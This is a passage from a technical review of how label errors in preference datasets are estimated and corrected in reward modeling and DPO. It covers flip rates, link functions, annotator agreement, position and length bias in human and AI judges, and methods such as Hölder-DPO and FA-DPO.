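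Both explanations give the same ranking for every pair, so the confounding does little harm if developers need only the ranking, but it matters for calibration. At a margin of 1, the clean probability is 0.731 if 10% of the labels are flips and 0.690 if none are, even though the recorded frequencies differ by only half a percentage point.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) contrasts two models of annotator error. The first gives each annotator a probability of reporting the correct label, which describes a careless annotator who sometimes picks the wrong response however obvious the choice. The second multiplies the margin by a trust parameter for each annotator, which describes someone with poor judgment who errs on close calls but gets the easy ones right. The trust parameter can be negative for someone who systematically prefers the worse response. Reversing the signs of all rewards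 and all trust parameters then leaves the probabilities unchanged. On close pairs, a careless annotator who reports the wrong label 10% of the time is nearly indistinguishable from an annotator with a trust parameter of 0.8.

Chains of comparisons can make up for a shortage of large margins, because margins add. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 68.5% of the time, and B to C equally often. If the flip rate is 0.1 and the scale is 1, both margins are 1, so the margin between A and C is 2 and annotators should prefer A to C 80.5% of the time. If there were no flips, the same two preferences would imply 82.5%. With about 370 comparisons of A with C, the standard error equals this gap of two percentage points. But each response typically appears in only one comparison, so a reward model has to build such chains from different responses with similar text, and its errors in doing so can be larger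 than the gap.

Some ambiguities of scale are only a choice of units and can be resolved without data. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, model a person's choices with a weighted sum of several rewards, divided by a temperature. Doubling both the weights and the temperature leaves the modeled choices unchanged, so they require the weights to add up to 1. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own noise level and proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both the rewards and the noise levels. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem by fixing the noise distribution in advance.

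That paper's remedy is to add labels for whether each response's value exceeds each of two thresholds. These labels identify both the reward and the noise level. If they contained no errors, they would also determine the clean probability for each pair, and the difference between that probability and the recorded frequency would give the flip rate.

Okabe and colleagues estimate the flip rate and the scale together and account for the correlation between the two estimates. They also add a prior, an assumption that very large or very small scales are unlikely. Without it, the scale can grow indefinitely when the reward orders nearly all the pairs as the labels do. The logistic curve then becomes a step, every clean preference favors the better response, and the fit counts all remaining disagreement as flips. Jerdee and Newman found that the choice of prior on the scale affected their numerical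 estimates for some of the sparser datasets, but not their qualitative conclusions.

### The choice of link function

The logistic function is one link function, meaning a function that converts a margin into a probability. Sun and colleagues show that the link is instead the cumulative normal curve if individual annotators' biases follow a normal distribution. This curve is close to the logistic curve for small margins but approaches 1 faster. The difference affects the estimated flip rate, which counts disagreement at large margins as error when it exceeds what the link predicts.

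If annotators follow the logistic link and make no recording errors, they prefer the better response 73.1% of the time at a margin of 1 and 98.2% of the time at a margin of 4. An analyst who assumes a normal link can match both figures with a suitable scale and a flip rate of 1.3%. At a margin of 2, the true frequency is 88.1% and the analyst's model predicts 88.8%. It takes about 2,200 comparisons at that margin for the gap to equal one standard error. A spurious error rate of 1.3% matters little when the true rate is 20%, but it is about a quarter of the 5% that Christiano and colleagues' assumption implies.

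The problem is worse when the link already has an error floor, as in Jerdee and Newman's α/2 + (1−α)σ(cΔ), where annotators answer at random with probability α. Adding a flip rate ε to this link has the same effect as raising α, so only the product (1−α)(1−2ε) is identifiable. If 10% of answers are random and annotators reverse another 5% of the labels, we can estimate the total flip rate of 9.5% from the data, but not how much comes from each source.

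Researchers in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, have long dealt with the same problem. They show people stimuli of varying difficulty and plot the share of correct answers against difficulty, which gives a curve called the psychometric function. Sometimes a participant lapses and gives an answer unrelated to the stimulus. *Psychophysical measurements in children* explains that individual lapses can't be detected, but that they lower the top of the curve by half the lapse rate, so a lapse rate of 5% limits accuracy to 97.5%. In some experimental designs, estimates of the lapse rate and the curve's slope also interact, just as the flip rate interacts with the scale of the reward.

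A common response is to fit the lapse rate along with the slope. *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments* lets the top of the curve lie up to 10 percentage points below perfect accuracy. This limit is wider than an earlier recommendation of 6 points because elderly participants and patients may be less attentive. Fitting the lapse rate reduces the bias from isolated lapses, but the chosen limit is itself an assumption about the error rate.

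Other experiments measure lapses on very easy stimuli. *Signal Detection Theoretic Estimates of the Murine Absolute Visual Threshold* tested mice with light about 16 times as intense as in its main measurements. *Psychophysics with children* used 16 easy "catch trials" per child. Most children made no errors, and the others generally made one or two, which correspond to lapse rates of 12.5% and 25%. With so few easy trials, a single error changes the estimated lapse rate by 12.5 percentage points.

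However, a participant with low sensitivity can make errors on even the easiest stimuli if the experiment is too hard. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* therefore counts errors as lapses only if they persist where the curve has leveled off. Similarly, the pairs with the largest margins in a preference dataset may still be close calls, so errors on them are not necessarily lapses.

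Researchers can learn the link from the data instead of choosing it. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) alternates between estimating the scores and fitting a curve that only has to rise with the difference between them. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, applies a similar idea to language models. One of his methods finds the best-fitting rising curve for each candidate language model and selects the candidate with the highest likelihood. He proves that, with enough data and under certain conditions, this leads to the best language model within a fixed distance of the starting model. A constant flip rate changes only the shape of the curve, so researchers don't need to know the rate to use this method.

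But this flexibility makes the flip rate harder to estimate. If the learned curve reaches 0.9 at the largest margin in the data, it may have leveled off because 10% of the labels are flips, or it may still be rising toward 1. Economists have studied whether this ambiguity can be avoided in survey data, where answers can also end up in the wrong category. Lewbel (2000) proved in *Identification of the Binary Choice Model with Misclassification* that binary choice models with such errors can be identified even if the distribution of the random influences on choice is unknown. Identification assumes unlimited data, though, and a finite dataset of close comparisons can leave a wide range of flip rates nearly equally likely.

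No link function can make a single reward fit some annotators' comparisons. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Under any single reward with independent noise, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The models violated this condition more than chance would explain, even when the wording of the question and the order of the options stayed the same. A constant flip rate cannot produce such violations, because it preserves the order of the probabilities. If developers use these models as annotators and fit one reward plus a flip rate to their labels, the estimated flip rate can include inconsistencies that are not recording errors.

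## Estimating one flip rate for a whole preference dataset

Using a single flip rate assumes that every label in a dataset is equally likely to be wrong. Researchers have estimated that rate, or something close to it, by fitting the flip equation along with the reward, training with a loss that gives little weight to implausible labels, or counting the labels that a trained model confidently contradicts. Published estimates range from about 1% to 48%, and much of that spread arises because the methods count different things as errors.

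### Fitting the flip rate along with the reward

Okabe and colleagues estimated a flip rate for 3,504 votes on 2,953 pairs of crystals. For each vote, a researcher in materials science or physics looked at two diagrams and chose the crystal with the flatter electron energy band. A neural network gives each crystal a reward. The flip equation scales the difference between two rewards and converts it into the probability of the recorded label.

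Choosing the reward, scale and flip rate that together best fit the labels makes the flip rate too low, because a large network can memorize its training labels, including the wrong ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are flips. If the network learns to reproduce 80 of them, only 20 still contradict its rewards, and the flip rate looks like 2% instead of 10%. In a test on some of the votes, the estimate was 6.8% on the comparisons used for training and 30.4% on held-out comparisons. Both estimates use an approximate margin that inflates them, so the gap between them is more informative than either figure alone.

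Okabe and colleagues avoid the problem with cross-fitting:

1. Divide the comparisons into five parts, keeping all votes on the same comparison together.
2. Train the reward on four parts. The training loss includes a provisional flip rate, which they then discard.
3. Freeze the reward and calculate the margins in the fifth part.
4. Use those margins to estimate the scale and the flip rate together, and average over the plausible scales to get a 95% interval for the flip rate.

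The last step matters because the flip rate and the scale are confounded. It also uses a prior that favors low flip rates, with a mean of 10%.

To check the method, they took 2,714 comparisons labeled by a formula that always picks the crystal with the narrower band, and reversed a known share of the labels. The table shows the estimates of that share from the exact margin and from the approximate one. The last column is derived from their report of how much more common flips were among the most suspicious labels than among randomly selected ones.

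| Labels reversed | Estimate, exact margin | Estimate, approximate margin | Flips among the most suspicious labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% | 21.1% | – |
| 5% | 3.5% | 25.0% | 33% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 31.1% | 34% |
| 20% | 27.8% | 38.3% | 38% |

With the exact margin, the 95% interval contained the true rate in all three tests with reversed labels, although the estimate at 20% was almost eight percentage points too high. The method was much worse at finding individual errors. About two thirds of the labels it ranked most suspicious were correct.

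The exact probabilities of diffusion models, the type of network that generates these crystals, are impractical to compute, so the approximate margin is usually used instead. The estimator counted the random error in this margin as label noise even when every label was correct. A reward model that generalizes poorly would have a similar effect, because a correct label looks like a flip when the model confidently misranks a new pair. Cross-fitting therefore removes a bias toward zero but leaves a risk of overestimating the flip rate. The 95% interval doesn't cover this risk because it is computed with the fitted reward held fixed.

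The check also doesn't include close calls on which people would disagree, because the formula always picks the narrower band, however small the difference. The results therefore show that the method can detect added flips, but not that it can tell them apart from sincere disagreement.

For the experts' votes, the estimate was 5.0%, with an interval from 0.8% to 9.2%. The approximate margin would have given 20%.

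### Shared disagreement with a fixed score

The experts voted against the numerical bandwidth score 21% of the time, about four times the estimated flip rate. Okabe and colleagues tested whether such departures were independent errors, using the separate set of 200 comparisons that ten experts had all judged. To account for difficulty, they grouped the comparisons by the difference in score between the two crystals and calculated how often two experts with independent errors would disagree within each group. Averaged over all pairs, the experts still disagreed at least 7.5 percentage points less often than expected.

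They then simulated experts who shared no criterion beyond the score but found some comparisons harder than others. Difficulty could reduce agreement with the score to 50%, but no lower. The gap averaged 3.6 points across 400 simulations and never reached 7.5. The finding that 44 of the 45 pairs of experts disagreed less than expected is weaker evidence, because 4% to 9% of the simulations matched it. On six comparisons, at least eight experts expressed a preference and at least 80% of those experts contradicted the score. The simulations produced an average of 0.48 such comparisons and never more than four.

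This supports the conclusion that most departures from the score reflect a common criterion. It also shows a limit of the flip rate, which counts only errors the reward cannot predict. If all the experts misread one kind of diagram in the same way, the reward would learn the misreading and the estimated flip rate would not change.

### Giving implausible labels less weight

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) describes another method, Hölder-DPO, which estimates the share of wrong labels while training a language model directly on preferences. The method is named after a family of measures of the distance between probability distributions.

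Let s be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. In ordinary DPO, each label's weight in training is proportional to 1−s. A label with s = 0.01 has a weight of 0.99, so flips on lopsided pairs have the most influence. Hölder-DPO multiplies this weight by s^γ, with γ = 2 by default, which reduces the same label's weight to about 0.0001. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that under Hölder-DPO the influence of a flip vanishes as the clean margin against it grows, which statisticians call redescending, and that DPO and four of its variants lack this property.

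The same factor can be used to estimate the flip rate. If flipped labels have s near 0, they add almost nothing to the average of s^γ, so the average over the recorded labels is about 1−ε times what clean labels would give. If clean labels would average 0.90 and the recorded labels average 0.72, the ratio is 0.8 and the estimated flip rate is 20%.

The argument assumes, as Fujisawa and colleagues state, that flipped labels have almost no probability under the clean model. Close calls violate this assumption. At a margin of 1, a vote for the worse response has a 27% probability under the clean model and a vote for the better one has 73%, so a flip in either direction produces a plausible label.

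The resulting shortfall has a simple formula, which Fujisawa, Adachi and Matsubara (2026) derive in *Generalised Robust Bayes for Joint Inference of Model and Contamination*. With unlimited data and the correct model, the estimate is

ε(1 − ρ/C),

where ρ is the average of s^γ over wrong labels and C is its average over clean ones. For pairs with a margin of 1 and γ = 2, ρ is 0.197 and C is 0.410, so the method would detect only 52% of the flips.

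Hölder-DPO uses a rougher version in practice, because C involves a sum over all possible data, which is intractable for text. Fujisawa and colleagues replace that sum with one over the recorded labels. The resulting ratio can never be below 1, which would mean that no dataset contains errors, so they multiply it by the average of s. The estimated share of clean labels becomes

(average of s) × (sum of s^γ) / (sum of s^(1+γ)).

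This is exact if the model gives every clean label a probability of 1 and every flipped label a probability of 0. The next table shows the results for γ = 2 when all pairs have the same margin and the model predicts the clean probabilities exactly.

| Margin of every pair | Ideal estimate, 10% flips | Practical estimate, no flips | Practical estimate, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 14.4% | 16.8% |
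| 2 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 16.6% |
| 4 | 9.8% | 1.8% | 11.2% |

At a margin of 4, both versions come close to the true rate. At a margin of 1, the practical version estimates 14% noise in data with no recording errors, and flipping 10% of the labels raises that estimate by only 2.4 percentage points.

The training loss creates a further problem for close calls. With γ = 2, the loss for a recorded label is 2s³ − 3s². Suppose the recorded label favors the first response with probability q, and let s now be the model's probability for that response. The slope of the average loss is 6s(1−s)(1−2q). If q is above 0.5, this is negative for every s between 0 and 1, so the loss is lowest at s = 1, whereas the cross-entropy loss is lowest at s = q. A model that fully minimized the training loss would be certain of every majority preference, and the estimator would count all sincere minority votes as flips,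 which is 27% of the labels at a margin of 1.

The cause is again that the sum over recorded labels leaves out the opposite outcome. Okabe and colleagues use a related loss that includes both outcomes and has its minimum at the correct probability. Fujisawa and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is coarse. In practice, a model may stop well short of certainty. Hölder-DPO also calculates its estimate on its training data, so memorized flips can lower the estimate.

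### Tests with planted flips

Fujisawa and colleagues first trained GPT2-large, a small language model, to continue movie reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. They kept only pairs whose sentiment scores differed by more than 0.1 and reversed between 10% and 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. The estimated flip rate was accurate up to a true rate of 20% and then leveled off.

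With 40% of the labels reversed, the estimate was 24% at the default γ of 2, 41% at γ = 6 and 44% at γ = 8. Choosing the best γ would require knowing the flip rate in advance. At the default, 93% of the labels the method flagged were real flips, but it found only about 2,200 of the 4,000 flips.

The estimates were also nearly perfect in a second test on Golden HH, a curated dataset of chatbot conversations. Its preferred answers come from GPT-4 and are probably easy to tell from the rejected ones. Both tests favor the method, because the first excludes the closest pairs and the second probably contains few.

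Fujisawa and colleagues then applied Hölder-DPO to the original HH-RLHF dataset, a large collection of human judgments about which chatbot answer is more helpful or less harmful. Without adding any flips, they estimated a flip rate of about 25%. Training on the data left after removing the flagged pairs improved the results of every method they compared, as judged by GPT-4. This is good evidence that the filter is useful, but not that the 25% estimate is accurate, because removing close or contested pairs might also help.

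### Counting labels that a model contradicts

Pan and colleagues audited five datasets with cleanlab, the confident learning software, which flags a label when a model's prediction for another class passes a threshold.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
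| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |

Pan and colleagues read the table as evidence that noise is widespread and sometimes severe. But each of their items is a single response labeled good or bad, and the datasets provide these labels in different ways. HelpSteer contains ratings of each response's helpfulness, UltraFeedback of its overall quality, and PKU-SafeRLHF of the severity of its harm. Pan and colleagues split these ratings into two classes at a threshold.

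HH-RLHF and SHP contain comparisons instead. The 321,600 items from HH-RLHF are exactly twice the number of comparisons in its training set (160,800), which suggests that every preferred response became a "good" item and every rejected response a "bad" one. Such labels can look wrong even when the comparison is right. If both answers to a question are poor, the better one is still labeled "good", but a model that judges it on its own may reasonably classify it as "bad".

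A weak predictor can also produce a high estimated flip rate when no labels are wrong. Suppose all labels are correct, and a calibrated model gives half of the items a 60% chance of being "good" and the other half a 40% chance. Its average prediction of "good" among items with that label is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, which becomes the threshold for the class. The threshold for "bad" is also 0.52. Every item in the 60% group passes the threshold for "good", but 40% of them are labeled "bad". Every item in the other group passes the threshold for "bad", but 40% of them are labeled "good". Confident learning therefore counts 40% of all labels as errors.

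The 39% for HH-RLHF could therefore reflect the difficulty of predicting a preference from one response as much as label quality. The same is true of SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit comments. The large gap between these two datasets and the other three doesn't show that their annotators were ten times as careless.

### Comparing the estimates with human agreement

Hölder-DPO estimates that about 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, and confident learning estimates 39%. Earlier work that Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that more than 25% of the dataset's labels are inconsistent, and gives a range of 20% to 40% for preference datasets in general. The figures look roughly compatible, but one method examines comparisons while the other examines single responses, and both can count sincere choices as errors.

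Agreement between annotators provides an independent check on the estimated flip rate. The formula that converts Cohen's kappa into a flip rate counts sincere disagreement as error, so for comparisons it gives a ceiling on the flip rate if annotators err independently. If the order of the responses is random, kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The experts in Okabe and colleagues' study agreed with one another on 86.5% of comparisons on average, which gives a ceiling of 7.3%. Their estimated flip rate of 5% is below this ceiling. If the rate was the same on both sets of comparisons, the experts' clean preferences agreed about 95% of the time.

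Agreement is much lower for chatbot answers. Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who introduced HH-RLHF in 2022, reported that the company's researchers agreed with crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If both groups flip labels at the same rate, that rate can be at most about 25%. If the researchers never make recording errors, the crowdworkers' rate can be at most 37%. The 39% estimate from confident learning exceeds both limits, so it is hard to interpret as a flip rate. The 25% estimate from Hölder-DPO is possible, but if both groups have equal error rates, it would mean that flipped labels account for almost all the disagreement and sincere differences about which answer is better account for almost none.

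The flip rate could also be much lower. Agreement could be 63% without any recording errors if the two groups have different preferences on 37% of the pairs. The ceiling also varies between projects. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so their flip rate was at most about 16%.

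### Flagged labels that may be correct

A method for finding flipped labels can mistake a sincere judgment for an error. Fujisawa and colleagues print two flagged examples from HH-RLHF, one in which a user asks for help taking an illegal drug and one in which a user asks for help hiding a camera among someone's belongings. In each case, both answers go along with the request, and the annotator preferred the slightly less informative one. Fujisawa and colleagues call these labels flips because the other answer is more helpful. But the dataset also covers harmlessness, and an annotator trying to limit harm would have chosen the same answer deliberately.

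Fujisawa and colleagues' method treats the majority view in the data as the truth and minority views as noise. They consider this reasonable for tasks such as removing toxic language, but inappropriate where people are forming opinions or deliberating. A developer who deletes every flagged pair treats minority views as noise across the whole dataset.

Even a single annotator may not have a fixed preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared scores that the same annotator gave on similar prompts and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. The median annotator was inconsistent on more than half of the pairs in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and on about a third in PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm. Some of the differences may be justified, because similar prompts are not identical.

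Standard reward modeling treats such variation as noise around a stable preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes instead that the labels shift with the annotator's state. A vote could then accurately record what the person preferred at the time and still contradict what they would choose an hour later. A second vote from the same annotator would reveal the change, but not which vote, if either, was a mistake.

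## Noise that depends on position, length or difficulty

The flip rate may vary from pair to pair. Annotators may make more errors when the better response appears second, when one response is much longer, or when the choice is hard. Position is the easiest of these to study because developers can randomize it. They can't change a response's length without changing the response, so a length bias is harder to separate from a genuine preference.

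### Errors that favor one position

As before, ε₀ is the error rate when the clean preference favors the first response, and ε₁ is the error rate when it favors the second. An annotator who tends to click the first response has a higher ε₁ than ε₀.

If a coin toss decides which response comes first, the clean preference favors the first response half the time. The share of labels that favor the first response is then

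½(1−ε₀) + ½ε₁ = (1−ε₀+ε₁) / 2.

If the two rates are equal, the share is 50%. A share of 54% implies that ε₁ − ε₀ = 2 × 0.54 − 1 = 0.08, and this calculation doesn't require checking any labels. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of the difference is 0.01.

The share determines only the difference between the two error rates. Rates of 0 and 0.08 produce a share of 54%, and so do rates of 0.30 and 0.38. But the average of the two rates is at least half their difference, so a share of 54% implies an average error rate of at least 4%.

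The formula applies only if the order of the responses is random. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human judgments on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Excluding ties, annotators preferred response A to response B in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. A strong position bias could explain this, but so could better language models supplying response A more often.

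Many preference datasets store only which response won, without the order in which the annotator saw the two. The two error rates then act as one. Suppose the clean preference favors response A over response B with probability p. The recorded label favors A with probability (1−ε₀)p + ε₁(1−p) when A comes first, and (1−ε₁)p + ε₀(1−p) when A comes second. Each order occurs half the time, so the overall probability is

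(1−ε̄)p + ε̄(1−p), where ε̄ = (ε₀+ε₁) / 2.

This is the flip equation, with the average of the two rates as the flip rate. For example, with rates of 0.06 and 0.14 and p = 0.9, A wins 86% of the time when it comes first and 78% when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, A wins 82% of the time, the same as with a flip rate of 0.10. Position bias therefore makes the labels noisier without favoring either response, as long as the order is random. If a developer always shows the newest model's answer first, the bias becomes part of the learned reward.

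*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* lets the two rates vary from pair to pair. However, its experiments reverse labels at random at one overall rate, so they do not test the method on position bias.

In the example, the gap between the two orders is eight percentage points for any p. A careless habit of clicking the first response would have this effect even on lopsided pairs. Position may instead matter mainly in close calls. Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver modeled such order effects in 1977 by extending the Bradley-Terry model, in effect adding a bonus to the margin of the response in the favored position. With a bonus of 0.16, a response with a margin of 0 is chosen 54% of the time in the favored position and 46% in the other, while one with a margin of 4 is chosen 98.5% and 97.9% of the time. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a method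 for removing position bias from AI judges, cites evidence that the judges' sensitivity to order varies with the difficulty of the comparison. Two constant error rates cannot explain this variation.

### Position bias in AI judges

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) asked three language models to judge 27,734 pairs in random order, and all three favored the second response. The last two columns of the table follow from the formula for the share of first choices.

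| Judge | Second response chosen | ε₀ − ε₁ | Lowest possible average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 53.1% | 0.062 | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.2% | 0.224 | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.1% | 0.042 | 2.1% |

The human labels for the same pairs favored the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. Wedgwood and colleagues took these labels from existing datasets and shuffled the responses afterwards, which would produce an even split whether or not the labelers had a position bias.

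Showing a judge each pair in both orders provides more information. Suppose the judge has a fixed opinion of each pair and makes independent errors. It then picks the first position both times with probability (1−ε₀)ε₁, and the second position both times with probability ε₀(1−ε₁). With ε₀ = 0.06 and ε₁ = 0.14, these probabilities are 13.2% and 5.2%. Their difference is again ε₁ − ε₀, or 0.08, and their sum is ε₀ + ε₁ − 2ε₀ε₁. The difference and sum together determine both rates if the rates add up to less than 1.

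Close calls inflate the estimated sum of the error rates. A judge that makes no errors but draws a fresh preference each time would pick the same position twice in 39% of pairs with a margin of 1. The sum therefore gives only an upper bound on the error rates, much as the agreement between two annotators does. The estimated difference remains correct because close calls add equally to the probability of picking the first position twice and the probability of picking the second twice.

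In several experiments, judges often chose the same position when they saw a pair in both orders. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each. When the judges had to pick a winner, they chose the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the setup. Random guessing would give 50%.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed experiments in which language models chose between model-written text and an alternative. Position decided the outcome for between 8% and 84% of the items in a run, with a median of 40%. If position decides 40% of items and the model-written text wins 80% of the rest, it wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 68% of comparisons across both orders. A flip rate of 0.2 would also reduce 80% to 68%.

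A judge can also be inconsistent without favoring either position on average. Mikhailov and colleagues calculated a position score for twelve judges. The score is the share of verdicts for the first response minus the share for the second, across both orders. Without ties, it equals ε₁ − ε₀. The average was 0.14, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B had the highest score, 0.48. Qwen3-32B scored −0.01 but gave the same verdict in both orders in only 68% of cases, compared with 87% for Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.00. Some of the inconsistent verdicts changed between a tie and a winner.

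The direction of position bias can change with the task or the prompt. Mikhailov and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose whichever response came first in both orders in 22% of comparisons, and whichever came second in 7%. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, the same model chose the second response in both orders 273 times and the first 27 times. Developers therefore need to measure position bias on their own data, with the prompt they plan to use.

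### Length as a bias or a preference

Suppose annotators favor longer answers, so that every 100 extra words add 0.5 to a response's margin. Response A is 200 words longer than response B, which gives it an advantage of 1.0, but B's content is better by 0.6. The total margin is 0.4 in A's favor, so annotators choose A 60% of the time.

Either B is the better response and the annotators have a length bias, or A is better because people value the extra detail. Adding 0.5 per 100 words to the reward gives exactly the same probability for every possible pair as treating it as annotator bias, so no number of comparisons can show which description is right. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) also concludes that, for judges in general, comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of a response from a judge's taste in presentation, and any correction rests on an assumption.

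An annotator who sometimes picks the longer response without reading is easier to detect. Such an annotator does this with probability α and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. As the margin grows, the better response's chance of winning approaches 1 if it is the longer one, but 1−α if it is the shorter one. The table compares such an annotator, with α = 0.1, to one who has a steady pull of 0.2 toward the longer response. Each cell gives the better response's chance of winning, first when it is longer and then when it is shorter.

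| Margin without the length effect | Sometimes just picks the longer answer | Steady pull toward length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% and 45% | 55% and 45% |
| 1 | 76% and 66% | 77% and 69% |
| 2 | 89% and 79% | 90% and 86% |
| 4 | 98% and 88% | 99% and 98% |

The two annotators look alike on close pairs, but at a margin of 4 the careless habit still lowers the shorter response's chance of being chosen by ten percentage points, while the steady pull lowers it by less than one. As with the flip rate, the evidence for telling them apart comes from lopsided pairs, which are probably scarce in preference data. The careless habit is also a form of two-rate noise, with error rates of α when the clean preference favors the shorter response and 0 when it favors the longer one. But developers can't randomize which response is longer, so the errors don't average out as position errors do. A reward model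 trained on these labels will learn to favor longer responses.

Distinguishing a steady length bias from a real preference requires evidence beyond the existing comparisons. One option is to have annotators compare an answer with a padded version that adds no information. A consistent preference for the padded version would be hard to defend as a judgment about content, though annotators may respond differently to padding than to useful detail.

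Another option is to compare the labels with those of people whose judgment the developer trusts. On the pairs collected by Mikhailov and colleagues, AI judges chose the longer response 64.9% of the time and humans 60.2%. For judgments of overall quality, the two groups barely differed when the responses were within 25% of each other in length. When one response was at least twice as long as the other, the judges chose the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. They caution that length and content vary together, so these figures do not isolate the effect of wordiness. The comparison also treats human choices as correct, so it would miss any length bias that people share with the judges.

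Wedgwood and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 favored longer, more formal answers to questions from an academic advice forum on Reddit, while the forum's users tended to prefer shorter, informal ones. People also disagree with one another about length, so developers have to decide whose preferences the reward should represent before they correct for length.

A correction suited to one judge may also be wrong for another. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested fifteen AI judges and found a strong preference for wordy answers in the cheap judges but none in the most capable. Correcting for length in a judge without this preference would create a bias toward short answers.

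### Errors on difficult comparisons

Annotators probably make more errors on difficult pairs, but these errors are hard to detect. At a margin of 0, the recorded labels split evenly whatever the flip rate. At a margin of 0.5, a flip rate of 0.3 reduces the better response's share of the labels from 62% to 55%, the same share as a margin of 0.2 with no errors. If the flip rate can vary freely with the margin, changing the flip rate has the same effect on the labels as changing the link function, the curve that converts margins into probabilities.

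Annotators could supply separate information about difficulty. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking them which of two preferences is stronger. If someone judges the preference for A over B to be stronger than the preference for C over D, the first pair should have the larger margin. Chittepu and colleagues use these answers to improve training, not to estimate label noise, but the answers could in principle help identify lopsided pairs, where a contrary label is more likely to be a mistake than a minority opinion.

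### Predicting the flip rate of each pair

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a separate flip rate for every pair from its features. Their method, Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), adds to DPO a small logistic model that predicts flips:

ε = σ(w·h + w₀).

Here h is a list of features, w contains their weights, and w₀ is a constant. The features cover three properties of the pair:

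- **Length:** the average length of the two responses and the difference between them.
- **Perplexity:** how predictable the language model finds the responses, on average, and how much they differ in this respect. Less predictable text may be harder for annotators to understand.
- **Reward:** the average of the two rewards that DPO implies, and the size of the margin between them.

FA-DPO uses the absolute value of every difference between the two responses, so its features are the same whichever response the label favors. It can therefore learn that annotators make more errors when the responses differ greatly in length, but not that they err toward the longer one. This means it can't correctly model an annotator who sometimes just picks the longer answer.

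FA-DPO's training loss is a forward correction with a different flip rate, ε, for each pair. If s is the probability the language model gives the recorded label before accounting for flips, the loss is −log[(1−ε)s + ε(1−s)]. The label has less influence as ε rises toward 0.5. For s = 0.1, the label's weight in training is 0.9 in ordinary DPO, 0.21 in FA-DPO with ε = 0.2, and zero with ε = 0.5. When ε is above 0.5, the weight is negative, and training pushes the language model toward the opposite label.

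FA-DPO first trains the language model with ordinary DPO, since neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels. It then alternates between updating the flip model and updating the language model, holding one fixed while it updates the other.

Xu and colleagues tested FA-DPO by flipping training labels according to each pair's features. They scored every pair with a separate logistic model, adjusted so that the desired share of pairs scored above 0.8, and flipped the labels of those pairs. The next table shows how often each model ranked unmodified test pairs correctly after training with 40% of the labels flipped.

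| Language model and dataset | Ordinary DPO | Best of four other methods | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| Pythia-1B, Golden HH | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 66.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 64.4% | 78.5% |

The gains are large, but the test suits the method unusually well. Xu and colleagues reversed every label above the threshold and none below it, so a model that finds the threshold can correct the reversed labels. This may be why FA-DPO did no worse on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels reversed than with 10% (70.8% against 67.2% for Pythia-1B). Real annotators who mislabel 30% of long pairs leave no such pattern, because most labels on those pairs are still correct. For the UltraFeedback tests, Xu and colleagues also removed pairs with close scores, where flips are hardest to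 tell from sincere choices.

FA-DPO's advantage was much smaller without planted flips. On the full UltraFeedback dataset, it ranked 73.1% of test pairs correctly, compared with 68.2% for ordinary DPO and 70.8% for the best alternative. When an AI judge compared each trained model's answers with the starting model's, FA-DPO and ordinary DPO had nearly the same win rate (66.9% and 67.0%). Xu and colleagues measured accuracy and win rates, which do not show whether the model's probabilities are calibrated.

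### The risk of predicting flips from the learned margin

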